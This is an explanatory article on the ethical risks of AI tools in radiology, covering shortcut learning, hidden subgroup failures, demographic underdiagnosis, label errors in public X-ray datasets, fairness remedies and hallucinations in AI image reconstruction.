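# Ethical challenges of AI in radiology: harms that human reviewers cannot readily detect, and how to catch them early

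## How AI is used in radiology and what makes a harm hard to see

Radiology uses images of the inside of the body to find and measure disease and to guide treatment. The images come from X-rays, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections from many X-ray measurements), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and other methods. A reader, usually a radiologist and in some countries a specially trained radiographer, interprets them and writes a report for the doctor who asked for the scan.

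Software has helped readers interpret images for about thirty years. Older programs looked for features that engineers defined by hand, such as a lesion's size, shape or texture. Most current programs use deep learning, in which training adjusts a model on a large set of labelled images until its outputs match the labels. Nobody specifies which patterns the model should use. An AI tool is a trained model and the software that delivers its output, installed in a hospital's imaging workflow.

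The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that contain AI. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the agency's log of device news, dates the latest update to 4 September 2026. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by a life-science consultancy, counts 1,614 entries in that version, with decisions up to 29 June. Radiology accounts for 135 of the 181 decisions dated 2026, or 75 percent, and a trade count to the end of 2025 gave it a similar share, 1,104 devices out of 1,451. Authorisations rose from 42 in the two decades to 2015 to 335 in 2025 alone. These figures are approximate because the FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive. An entry means that a company may sell the device, but doesn't show whether any hospital uses it.

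### One scan, from the machine to the ward

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache, and the doctor asks for a head CT to look for bleeding.

A radiographer chooses a protocol (the settings for dose, slice thickness and contrast dye) and runs the scan. AI may also make this choice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, mentions research on models that select the study and the protocol. The scanner measures how much radiation passes through the head at each angle, and reconstruction software computes the picture from these measurements. AI can be used in this step too, typically to reduce noise so that a faster or lower-dose scan still looks clean. The consultancy Innolitics counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the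 second quarter of 2026, and 23 of them were AI inside hardware or platforms of various kinds, including those that acquire and reconstruct images.

The finished images go to the hospital's picture archive (PACS). Each file is in a standard format, DICOM, with a header that records details such as the machine and the type of scan. A second standard, HL7, carries messages between hospital systems. Routing software uses both to send the relevant slices of each patient's scan to the right AI tool. Brady and colleagues point out that routing by header alone often fails, because headers are often incomplete and the names of scan series vary a great deal. Some scans therefore never reach the tool, and a reader who sees no alert on one of them may assume that the tool checked it and found nothing.

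Several kinds of tool can now analyse the headache patient's scan. The FDA names four types in a notice about a petition to exempt some radiology software from review before sale: triage and notification software, combined detection and diagnosis software, diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer, and medical image analysers. A triage tool checks for signs of a bleed and, if it finds them, moves the scan up the radiologist's worklist. Detection software marks a suspicious spot, and diagnostic software suggests what the spot is. Measurement tools outline a structure and give its size or volume. A tool may run before the radiologist reads the scan, during the reading, or afterwards as a second opinion. If a triage tool misses a bleed, the scan isn't moved up the worklist, and the radiologist may read it correctly but two hours too late.

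According to Brady and colleagues, most hospitals send the AI tool's output only to PACS, where the treating doctor can see it without knowing how accurate the tool is, and the radiologist usually cannot correct it.

Newer tools draft all or part of the radiology report. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Medical Brief that he expects them to save significant time. Many of these tools use generative models, which produce text or images. In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate generative devices across medicine, saying they may pose risks that earlier software and AI devices do not.

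In autonomous reading, the tool issues a result that no radiologist reviews. In January 2024, Brady and colleagues knew of only a few such products, in limited markets. Nearly all the tools approved at the time supplemented a radiologist's interpretation.

A doctor then decides whether to treat the patient or send them home based on a few sentences in the radiology report. An error from any earlier stage looks the same as the rest of the report.

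### Counting errors

Measuring a tool's accuracy requires a reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true diagnosis. This may be a tissue sample, findings at surgery, later scans, or agreement among several experts. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool correctly flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool correctly clears. Prevalence is the share of all examined patients who have the disease.

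Suppose that 1,000 patients have a head CT, that 5 percent of them have a bleed, and that a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent each. (The figures are invented and describe no product.)

| | Tool flags a bleed | Tool flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed present | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
| No bleed | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
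| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 alarms, 45 are correct, or 32 percent. This share, the positive predictive value, is the accuracy a radiologist sees when checking alarms, and it changes with prevalence even when the tool stays the same. If only 1 percent of patients had a bleed, the tool would raise 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about 8 percent of alarms would be correct. At a prevalence of 20 percent, 69 percent would be correct. Brady and colleagues therefore suggest that a hospital might run a tool only where the disease is common. Their example is pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung, which is more common among inpatients than among everyone who has a chest X-ray.

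The right-hand column matters more for hidden harm. The tool does not flag 860 scans, and five of those patients are bleeding. A reader who wants to catch the tool's misses has to find one scan in 172, and it is hard to stay suspicious when the tool is right about the other 171.

The table is also only as accurate as its reference standard. Later scans and surgical findings take time to collect, so hospitals that want to check a working tool often compare its output with the radiologist's final report. Brady and colleagues accept the report as a substitute but warn that it may be weaker evidence than the labels in the original validation studies. If the tool and the radiologist both overlook a bleed, the patient is counted in the second row of the table instead of the top row, and the miss is recorded as a correct result.

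### What the radiology societies asked for

In *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Geis, Brady and colleagues (2019) wrote on behalf of seven European and North American societies that AI in radiology should promote well-being, minimise harm, and distribute benefits and harms justly among those it affects. They warned that wide use could raise the risk of systemic errors with serious consequences, because a flawed tool can repeat one error wherever hospitals install it, whereas a careless radiologist harms only their own patients. They also called for continuous monitoring after installation, with a procedure for finding the causes of problems and correcting them. The published summary does not specify how often to check or what to check against.

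The 2024 statement filled in much of that. Its five societies, from the United States, Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand, told hospitals to expect a tool's accuracy to fall over time as scanners, settings and patients change (called drift). They asked for a re-evaluation at least once a year, but the statement is inconsistent about what this involves. The key statements call for a yearly re-evaluation of every tool's performance, while the take-home points of the same section call for a yearly re-evaluation of the *need* to assess performance, which is much weaker. The societies also advised hospitals to record what their scans look like when they accept a tool, watch for departures from that baseline, and decide in advance who acts, and how, when a tool fails. They prefer a shared registry that collects each tool's results, the scan settings and patient characteristics from many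 hospitals, though they concede that most institutions could not afford to build continuous monitoring themselves.

Brady and colleagues also propose looking beyond the error rate when assessing risk. For each kind of error, a hospital should ask how often it happens, how likely someone is to notice it, how likely that person is to correct it, and what follows if nobody does. They give no formula, but a rough one would be: expected harm = frequency × (1 − chance of noticing × chance of correcting once noticed) × severity. For example, suppose two hospitals use the same tool, with the same published accuracy, and it misses the five bleeds in the table at each. If readers correct every miss they notice, one patient goes home with a bleed from a hospital whose readers notice four of the five, compared with four patients from a hospital whose readers notice only one.

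Much therefore depends on whether users notice a failure, and the 2024 statement is too reassuring on this point. It says that users typically catch a diagnostic or triage tool's failures in individual patients before the report is final, and it cites no study for this claim. The claim may well be true of gross errors, such as an alarm over an obviously normal scan, but it is probably untrue in at least four situations.

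### Four reasons a reader misses a harm

Sometimes the cause of a harm is not visible in the image. A model may base its output on features that Geis and colleagues call "too subtle for humans to detect", or on something unrelated to disease, and a radiologist looking at the same scan cannot tell. The image itself may also be wrong. Brady and colleagues cite guidance from the British medicines regulator on which software faults manufacturers should report, and one of its examples is software that degrades how anatomy and disease appear on an MRI. Radiologists can judge only the image on the screen, so if processing has blurred a small lesion into its surroundings, they cannot find it by looking more carefully.

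Other harms exist only as a pattern across many patients. Brady and colleagues imagine a hospital with several CT scanners where a bleed-detection tool gets worse on one machine after a software upgrade. Suppose, using the table's numbers, that 10 of the 50 patients with bleeds went through the upgraded scanner, and that the tool missed four of them and one of the other 40. Overall sensitivity is still 90 percent, but it is only 60 percent on the upgraded scanner. If five radiologists share the work, each sees one miss on average, which looks like bad luck. Only someone who sorts the results by scanner would find the fault. In a real case, users of a commercial breast-screening tool had to reset its decision threshold after an update greatly changed the share of women it marked for recall, a shift that no single mammogram could have revealed.

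An AI tool can also sway the radiologist who is meant to check it. The case for human review depends on the radiologist and the tool making different mistakes. Langlotz offers a hypothetical tool that finds 95 percent of lung nodules where radiologists find 90. If their misses were independent, together they would overlook one nodule in 200. If the radiologist always went along with the tool, they would overlook one in 20. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Nina Kottler, a radiologist who co-wrote the 2024 statement, asks how to make sure that radiologists accept the tool whenever it is right and dismiss it whenever it is wrong. In the Spanish version of the article in El Espectador, she warns that AI can shift radiologists' level of suspicion without their noticing. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's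 own judgement is usually called automation bias. Brady and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category. Readers swayed in this way are poorly placed to report the problem, because the opinion still feels like their own.

Finally, the outcome may appear months later. Suppose a tool reads a mammogram and gives the woman a low risk score for developing breast cancer. Nobody can check the score that day because, as Brady and colleagues note, only long-term clinical data can validate such scores. By the time a tumour appears, the woman may be under the care of another hospital, where nobody connects it with the old score. The evidence that companies publish before sale rarely covers patients' health outcomes. A review of 691 FDA-cleared AI devices, cited by IntuitionLabs,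 found that such outcomes were reported for fewer than 1 percent.

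## Model errors that do not show in a single scan

A model can learn to match its training labels by using a sign of disease in the lung, or by using a mark in the corner of the film that happens to correlate with the diagnosis. Training does not distinguish between the two. A feature like the mark, which predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut. A tool that relies on a shortcut can be right on scan after scan, and a radiologist who agrees with its answers has no reason to ask which features they depend on.

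### How a pneumonia model came to depend on the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept a third set from Indiana for testing. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 1.2 percent of NIH's and 1.0 percent of Indiana's. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software there also counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

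The researchers scored their models by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen scan with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana. When the X-rays from the two training hospitals were scored separately, it got 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on NIH's. It seems odd that both scores are lower than the combined 0.931, since the combined set contains only X-rays from those two hospitals.

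AUC compares pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, and measures how often the model ranks the pneumonia X-ray higher. A model can therefore score well by recognizing the hospital. Going by the two pneumonia rates, about 92 percent of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would get 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74 percent, of the pairs right. In another 25 percent, both X-rays come from the same hospital and the rule is right half the time, which brings the AUC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and got 0.861.

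A model can use the rule only if it can identify the hospital an X-ray came from. A network trained to do this was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own, perhaps because of differences in processing or compression.

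The team then varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent.

| Pneumonia rate in the training set | AUC, new X-rays from the same two hospitals | AUC, X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

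As the hospital became a better guide to the diagnosis, the model's test score rose and its performance elsewhere fell. A developer who looked only at the middle column would have picked the worst model. (Indiana had just 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are rough. In the study's ordinary comparisons, without the altered rates, performance dropped significantly at an outside hospital in three cases out of five.)

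Training a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in more than 6,000 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

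### COVID-19, and the limits of testing elsewhere

During the pandemic, many groups published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models from similar data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positive cases were 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in journal articles, and the negative cases came from the NIH, so any difference between the two sources, however trivial, separated the sick from the healthy perfectly. When the team tested the models on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on the original set also did badly, even though the sick and the healthy in the Spanish set came from the same region.

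Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the output highlighted the lungs in some images, but also left-right markers, image borders and shoulders. A heat map only suggests a cause, so the researchers tested the markers by swapping them between X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient who didn't have it and fell nearly 300-fold for the patient who did. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

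The usual safeguard against shortcuts is to test a model at a hospital that supplied none of the training data. DeGrave and colleagues show that this test can miss shortcuts that also work at the new hospital. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) at new hospitals as well as old ones. If men are more often positive for COVID-19 at both, a model can gain accuracy at both from sex alone. The team concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

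*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from the same Valencian image bank as DeGrave's Spanish positives. A collection can evidently pass a check for two particular shortcuts and still give a model other shortcuts when it is combined with scans from elsewhere.

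All of these were research models, so the experiments do not show how many of the tools now on sale rely on shortcuts. More recent work treats the problem as unsolved. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from March 2025, cites shortcut learning as a major reason why the first year of the pandemic produced no clinically usable imaging models. It adds that the problem affects other diseases and other model designs, and that more training data doesn't necessarily help. These claims are based on earlier studies, not a new experiment.

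The newest direct evidence concerns vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with their written reports and need no disease labels. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the model CheXzero. Its internal representation of an X-ray contained information about the patient's age, sex and race, which nobody had trained it to record. The researchers suspect that this information, and similar information about support devices, contributes to the model's missed diagnoses, but they haven't shown that it does. Testing this would require something like the marker swap.

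### A good average over a weak subgroup

Suppose 1,000 patients have the disease that a tool looks for. The disease looks typical in 900 of them, and the tool finds 95 percent of these cases. It looks different in the other 100, and the tool finds half. The tool finds 905 patients in total (855 + 50), a sensitivity of 90.5 percent, which would satisfy a buyer who had asked for 90. Yet 50 of the 95 patients it misses are among the 100 unusual cases, a tenth of the total. If the tool missed all 100 unusual cases, its overall sensitivity would still be 85.5 percent.

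Looking at the small group separately is of limited help because it has so few patients. A hospital that tested the tool on 100 sick patients would have about ten with the unusual appearance. If the tool found five of the ten, its true sensitivity in that group could plausibly be from 19 to 81 percent.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines model errors in subgroups that nobody has labelled. Its most worrying example is pneumothorax, an air leak that doctors treat by putting a drain in the chest. The drain is much easier to see on an X-ray than the thin edge of a collapsed lung. In the public test set, 80 percent of the X-rays with a pneumothorax also showed a drain. A widely copied model had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain, and 0.77 for those without.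 The model therefore performed worse on the patients who still need treatment, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

A test at another hospital might well miss this fault, since hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. Zech and colleagues had warned a year earlier that a model using the same shortcut in an emergency department might clear patients because nobody had treated them yet.

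Shortcuts are only one cause of these errors. A hip-fracture model found 98.1 percent of fractures overall, but only 90.0 percent of subtle fractures and 91.1 percent of fractures through the neck of the thigh bone. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, but these are hard for anyone to see and are presumably the ones radiologists most want help with. Poor performance on a subgroup doesn't always matter, though. A model that sorted limb X-rays into normal and abnormal did poorly on worn joints (AUC 0.76, against 0.91 overall), and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this unlikely to harm anyone, because worn joints are rarely a surprise or an emergency.

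They tried three ways to find such groups. An expert can list the subtypes in advance and label the test set accordingly, but this is slow and finds only what the expert thought of. Someone can look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how a radiologist spotted the drains. Software can also group the test images by the model's internal features and compare error rates between groups. For pneumothorax, the software produced a high-error group, in which 17 percent of the X-rays showed a drain, and a low-error group, in which 84 percent did. On the limb X-rays, the same method produced no useful groups.

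To find groups of scans on which a model fails, hospitals mostly rely on what their records already contain, such as age, sex and scanner. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always follow those categories. A drain, for example, is visible in the image but often isn't recorded in any field that a computer can sort by. Software can look for groups in the network's internal features instead, but those features may no longer contain the difference that would identify the group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that this is because training pushes a network to disregard irrelevant variation between images.

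### Recognising race in an X-ray

Radiologists generally assume they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to predict patients' self-reported race from mammograms, chest CT, and X-rays of the chest, hand and neck. On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.91 or higher elsewhere. On CT from other hospitals, it was 0.87 to 0.90 when the researchers averaged over all of a patient's slices, and on mammograms it was 0.81.

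The researchers then tested whether simpler factors could explain the model's ability to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density and age together with 0.61, and the disease labels with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build combined reached only 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density barely changed the model's performance.

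The models still worked on degraded images. Their AUC stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 × 160 pixels or more and was better than chance even at 4 × 4. It was 0.74 to 0.80 on images with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. In most cases, the models did nearly as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They also worked on images filtered to keep only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays. The team did not find out which features the models used.

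Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging to guess patients' race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did barely better than chance. A simple classifier using CheXzero's internal features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) provides some contrary evidence from the same kind of experiment on ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex well, including at other hospitals, but their race predictions were less accurate and transferred poorly. The paper concludes that the models had picked up other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. The two results could both be right if heart ultrasound contains less of whatever the X-ray models found.

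None of this proves that a diagnostic tool works less well for some patients. Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race, which shows that the information is in the image and that a network can extract it. Harm would follow only if a model trained to find disease used that information and made more mistakes for some patients as a result. They acknowledge that they "did not establish new disparities", but a few lines later they write that models appear to use the ability to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. Their own experiments don't support that stronger claim, which rests on other people's studies of error rates. The experiments do show that radiologists cannot rule the problem out by looking at a scan, because they cannot see the relevant information.

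### Who gets a false all-clear

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totaling about 700,000 chest X-rays. They then measured the rate of underdiagnosis, which they defined as a model giving the result "no finding" to a patient whose label listed a disease. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital and the only one of the three that recorded race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

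Two of the three collections showed the same pattern by age and sex. In the NIH collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. Only 37 test images of patients over 80 had the "no finding" label, and the NIH hospital admits people for illnesses it is studying, so this exception may not mean much.

The groups with more false all-clears also had fewer false alarms. The researchers therefore ruled out noise, because a model that was merely less accurate for these patients would tend to make more mistakes of both kinds. One of the remaining explanations is that the model tends to give these groups' X-rays lower scores. A single cut-off turns the scores into "finding" or "no finding", so lower scores produce more false all-clears and fewer false alarms, even if the model ranks patients equally well in every group. Moving the cut-off would then close part of the gap, but it would not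 help if the model could not tell sick from healthy patients in these groups.

Which group appears worse off also depends on how errors are counted. Suppose (with invented figures) that 100 of 1,000 young patients are ill and the tool misses 30 percent of them, while 600 of 1,000 older patients are ill and it misses 15 percent. It correctly clears 90 percent of healthy people in both groups. An ill young patient is twice as likely as an ill older one to get a false all-clear. But of the 840 young patients whom the tool clears, 30 are ill, or 3.6 percent, compared with 90 of 450 older patients, or 20 percent. By this second measure, older patients fare worse. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal in their data, with women and younger people faring better by the second measure, and attributed it to differences in prevalence. They treat underdiagnosis, the first measure, as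 more important because it delays care, which seems right for a triage tool.

Vision-language models showed the same problem in tests by Yang and colleagues, even though they don't learn from disease labels that somebody assigned. On 666 X-rays with expert labels, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, with AUCs from 0.917 to 0.938 for three findings. But its rate of missed disease differed more between the sexes, between age groups and between Black and white patients than the radiologists' rate did. With so few X-rays, the results for a group such as Black women probably depend on a small number of patients. On the much larger MIMIC-CXR dataset, the rate of false all-clears was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

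The comparison with radiologists matters because these tools are usually defended on the grounds that a human checks the result. If the radiologists' errors are more evenly spread than the tool's, each time they defer to it the department's errors move closer to the tool's pattern, although no single deferral would look like discrimination.

### Errors in the labels

The counts above are accurate only if the labels are right. In the big public collections, software assigns most labels by searching the radiologist's written report for mentions of a disease. These labels reflect what the radiologist chose to write down, which may not be everything visible in the scan.

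*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) checked the MIMIC-CXR labels for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Radiologists reviewed 2,160 studies and found the condition in 1,080. The public labels marked 14 of those 1,080 (1.3 percent) as positive. Agreement between the labels and the radiologists was 0.01, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher for fluid around the lung (0.32) and partial lung collapse (0.12).

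The software had rarely misread anything. Of the 1,066 missed cases, only 55 had a report stating that the heart was not enlarged. The reports for the other 1,011 didn't mention the heart's size, and 979 of these cases were labeled "No Finding". The patients were hospital inpatients, and when a doctor asks whether a patient has pneumonia, the report may answer that question without mentioning that the heart has been enlarged for years.

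Nearly half of the "No Finding" studies showed an enlarged heart, but this cannot be used to estimate how common it is in the whole collection, because the researchers chose the studies so that half were positive. They also left out portable X-rays and patients who had been in intensive care.

Bad labels damage the test as well as the training. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have an enlarged heart, that the reports mention it in 60, and that developers use those reports both to train a tool and to test it. A tool that learns to imitate the reports perfectly will flag the 60 and nobody else. Its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 100 percent, while its true sensitivity is 60 percent. A better tool that flags all 100 also gets a measured sensitivity of 100 percent, but the test counts its 40 extra correct answers as false alarms, and its measured specificity drops to about 96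 percent. The better tool has the worse score, and holding back more test data from the same source would not reveal the mistake. (The reference standard can also deteriorate after installation, if the reports that a hospital checks against were themselves influenced by the tool.)

This also affects the fairness studies, because the underdiagnosis rates for MIMIC-CXR depend on the same "No Finding" label. If a report omits a patient's enlarged heart and the model clears the patient, the study counts the model as correct. The true number of false all-clears is therefore probably higher than the published one. If radiologists omit findings more often for some groups than for others, the gaps between groups could also be larger or smaller than they appear. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that doctors already underdiagnose some groups, that labels taken from clinical records may carry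 the same bias, and that a model can then amplify it. They also note that nobody had checked whether the labelling software works equally well for all groups.

Using expert labels is the obvious solution, but it isn't clear how much they would improve a model. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues trained a model on their expert labels and got an AUC of 0.853, but they couldn't compare it with a model trained on the original labels, because those contained almost no positive cases. Relabelling is also expensive, and radiologists disagree with one another.

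### The dispute over remedies

A model can be trained to ignore information it shouldn't rely on. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, did this for the direction of the X-ray beam, which often differs between very ill patients and those who can stand. They used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the direction from the first network's features, and the first network is penalised whenever the prediction is correct. The resulting model did better at outside hospitals than a standard one.

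It worked because the researchers knew which feature to remove and had a record of it for each image. Gichoya and colleagues doubt the same could be done for race, because it remained predictable after every reasonable image degradation they tried. They would rather developers measured the differences in error and designed models to equalise outcomes.

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, but developers can also use a method called GroupDRO, which minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest. *Beyond Metadata* points out that developers need to know the groups, or at least a good approximation to them, to use methods like this. Such methods would do little for the patients without a chest drain unless someone had first noticed that the drain mattered.

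The simplest correction keeps the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several problems with this. Racial categories have unclear boundaries, and people may describe themselves differently at different times. Small groups provide too little data to set a cut-off accurately, and Native American patients supplied only 0.29 percent of the images in their MIMIC-CXR data. The number of cut-offs also grows quickly when categories are combined. Sex, age, race and insurance in the same data would require 2 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 180 cut-offs.

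Their most serious objection is that equal error rates may require making the tool worse. In another invented example, two groups each have 1,000 ill patients, and a tool finds 90 percent of them in group A and 80 percent in group B, with the same rate of false alarms in both. Lowering the cut-off for group B would find more of its ill patients, but also give more of its healthy patients false alarms and unnecessary tests. If the tool is less able to tell sick from healthy in group B, no cut-off will match group A on both measures. The only way left to equalise them is to make the results for group A worse, for instance by discarding one in nine of its correct alarms at random. Both groups then have a sensitivity of 80 percent, but the number of missed patients rises from 300 to 400 and nobody in group B benefits.

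It is hard to see how a hospital could defend that last step to the 100 extra patients. But this objection applies to equality reached by making results worse. It doesn't count against better images or labels for group B, or against a lower cut-off where the extra false alarms have minor consequences. Nor does it show that an existing gap is unavoidable. Some gaps arise because a disease is harder to see in some patients, for example because of their age, and others come from the data, but readers can't tell which from a table of error rates.

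A correction may also fail when the tool moves to another hospital. A cut-off carries over only if a score means the same thing at both hospitals, and Zech and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They compared predicted with actual risk at each hospital, where a slope of 1 means that the two rise together, and found slopes from 0.047 to 10.4. They weren't testing fairness corrections, so the evidence is indirect, but cut-offs that equalised two groups at Mount Sinai would have had little chance of doing so at the NIH. Any such correction therefore needs a new subgroup test at each hospital before it is used there. Athukorala, Ahmed and Nowrozy (2026), in *Ethical and Governance Challenges of AI in Medical Imaging and Diagnostics*, reviewed 156 sources and found that researchers often propose technical fixes for bias but have tested them mostly on past data and seldom on patients as they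 arrive.

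## Altered images, drafted reports and false scans

A radiologist who doubts an AI tool's conclusion can check the scan, but this helps only if the scan is an accurate record of the patient. AI now helps to produce many of the images that radiologists read and drafts some of the reports they sign. It can also generate X-rays of patients who don't exist.

### How software fills in missing measurements

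An MRI scanner records radio signals from the body as a series of lines, and a computer calculates the image from them. The hardware limits how fast the lines can be recorded, so the main way to shorten a scan is to record fewer of them. The measurements y are related to the image x by y = Ax, where A is a matrix that describes the scanner. In a shortened scan, y contains fewer numbers than x has pixels, so many different images can satisfy the equation exactly. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* points out that this is generally true even without noise or errors in the model of the scanner.

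Reconstruction software therefore needs assumptions about what scans normally look like. In older methods, engineers specified these assumptions, for example that neighbouring pixels are usually similar. A neural network learns them from the complete scans of earlier patients.

Suppose that a scan measures only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and that the sum is 10. In 99 of every 100 training scans with this sum, the pixels were 5 and 5. In the other one they were 9 and 1, because of a tiny bright lesion. A network that minimises the average squared error will output the mean, 5.04 and 4.96. This is almost exactly right for 99 patients, and it erases the lesion of the hundredth. The output still adds up to 10, so a check against the measurements finds nothing wrong. The opposite error arises in the same way: if most training scans had a small blood vessel at that spot, the network would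 tend to draw one in a patient who has none. (A real network uses all the measurements together, which narrows the choice a great deal, but not to a single image.)

In low-dose CT, the scanner may take all its measurements, but each is noisier because fewer X-rays reach the detector. A faint lesion can look nearly the same as a patch of noise, so software that removes the noise may also remove the lesion. Researchers call it a hallucination when reconstruction adds or removes details in a way that looks realistic.

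### Lost symbols and false vessels

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT. In one test they added small playing-card symbols and letters to the images, as stand-ins for details such as a tumour, and checked whether these survived reconstruction. A CT network trained only on images of ellipses lost all the added symbols and letters. One MRI network blurred them badly. Another, Deep MRI, preserved them completely, although its training images contained none.

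In a second test, an algorithm searched for a tiny change r to the image that would alter the network's output as much as possible. It made ‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ large while keeping ‖r‖ small, where f is the network, y is the scan data and A converts an image into scan data. Deep MRI did badly on this test. A change too small to see produced false structures that a doctor would find hard to dismiss, while a conventional method coped with the altered data. A good result on one test therefore did not predict a good result on the other. With three of the networks, extra measurements made the images worse when they should have improved them.

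Searching for the worst possible change doesn't show how often such changes happen in hospitals, a question Antun and colleagues left open. The contrast with conventional methods is also disputed. According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues found that conventional methods have the same weaknesses and that the networks were more robust. The two-pixel example makes this plausible, since a conventional method that assumes neighbouring pixels are similar would also have erased the lesion.

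*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which the organisers removed three quarters or seven eighths of the measurements from complete scans of patients' brains and asked research groups to reconstruct the images from the rest. Six radiologists compared the best entries with the complete scans. One entry contained a false blood vessel, possibly because of nearby surgical staples, and another contained a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled gap. In some cases the software had made an abnormality look like a normal part of the brain. Several radiologists said that none of the images reconstructed with seven eighths of the measurements missing would be acceptable.

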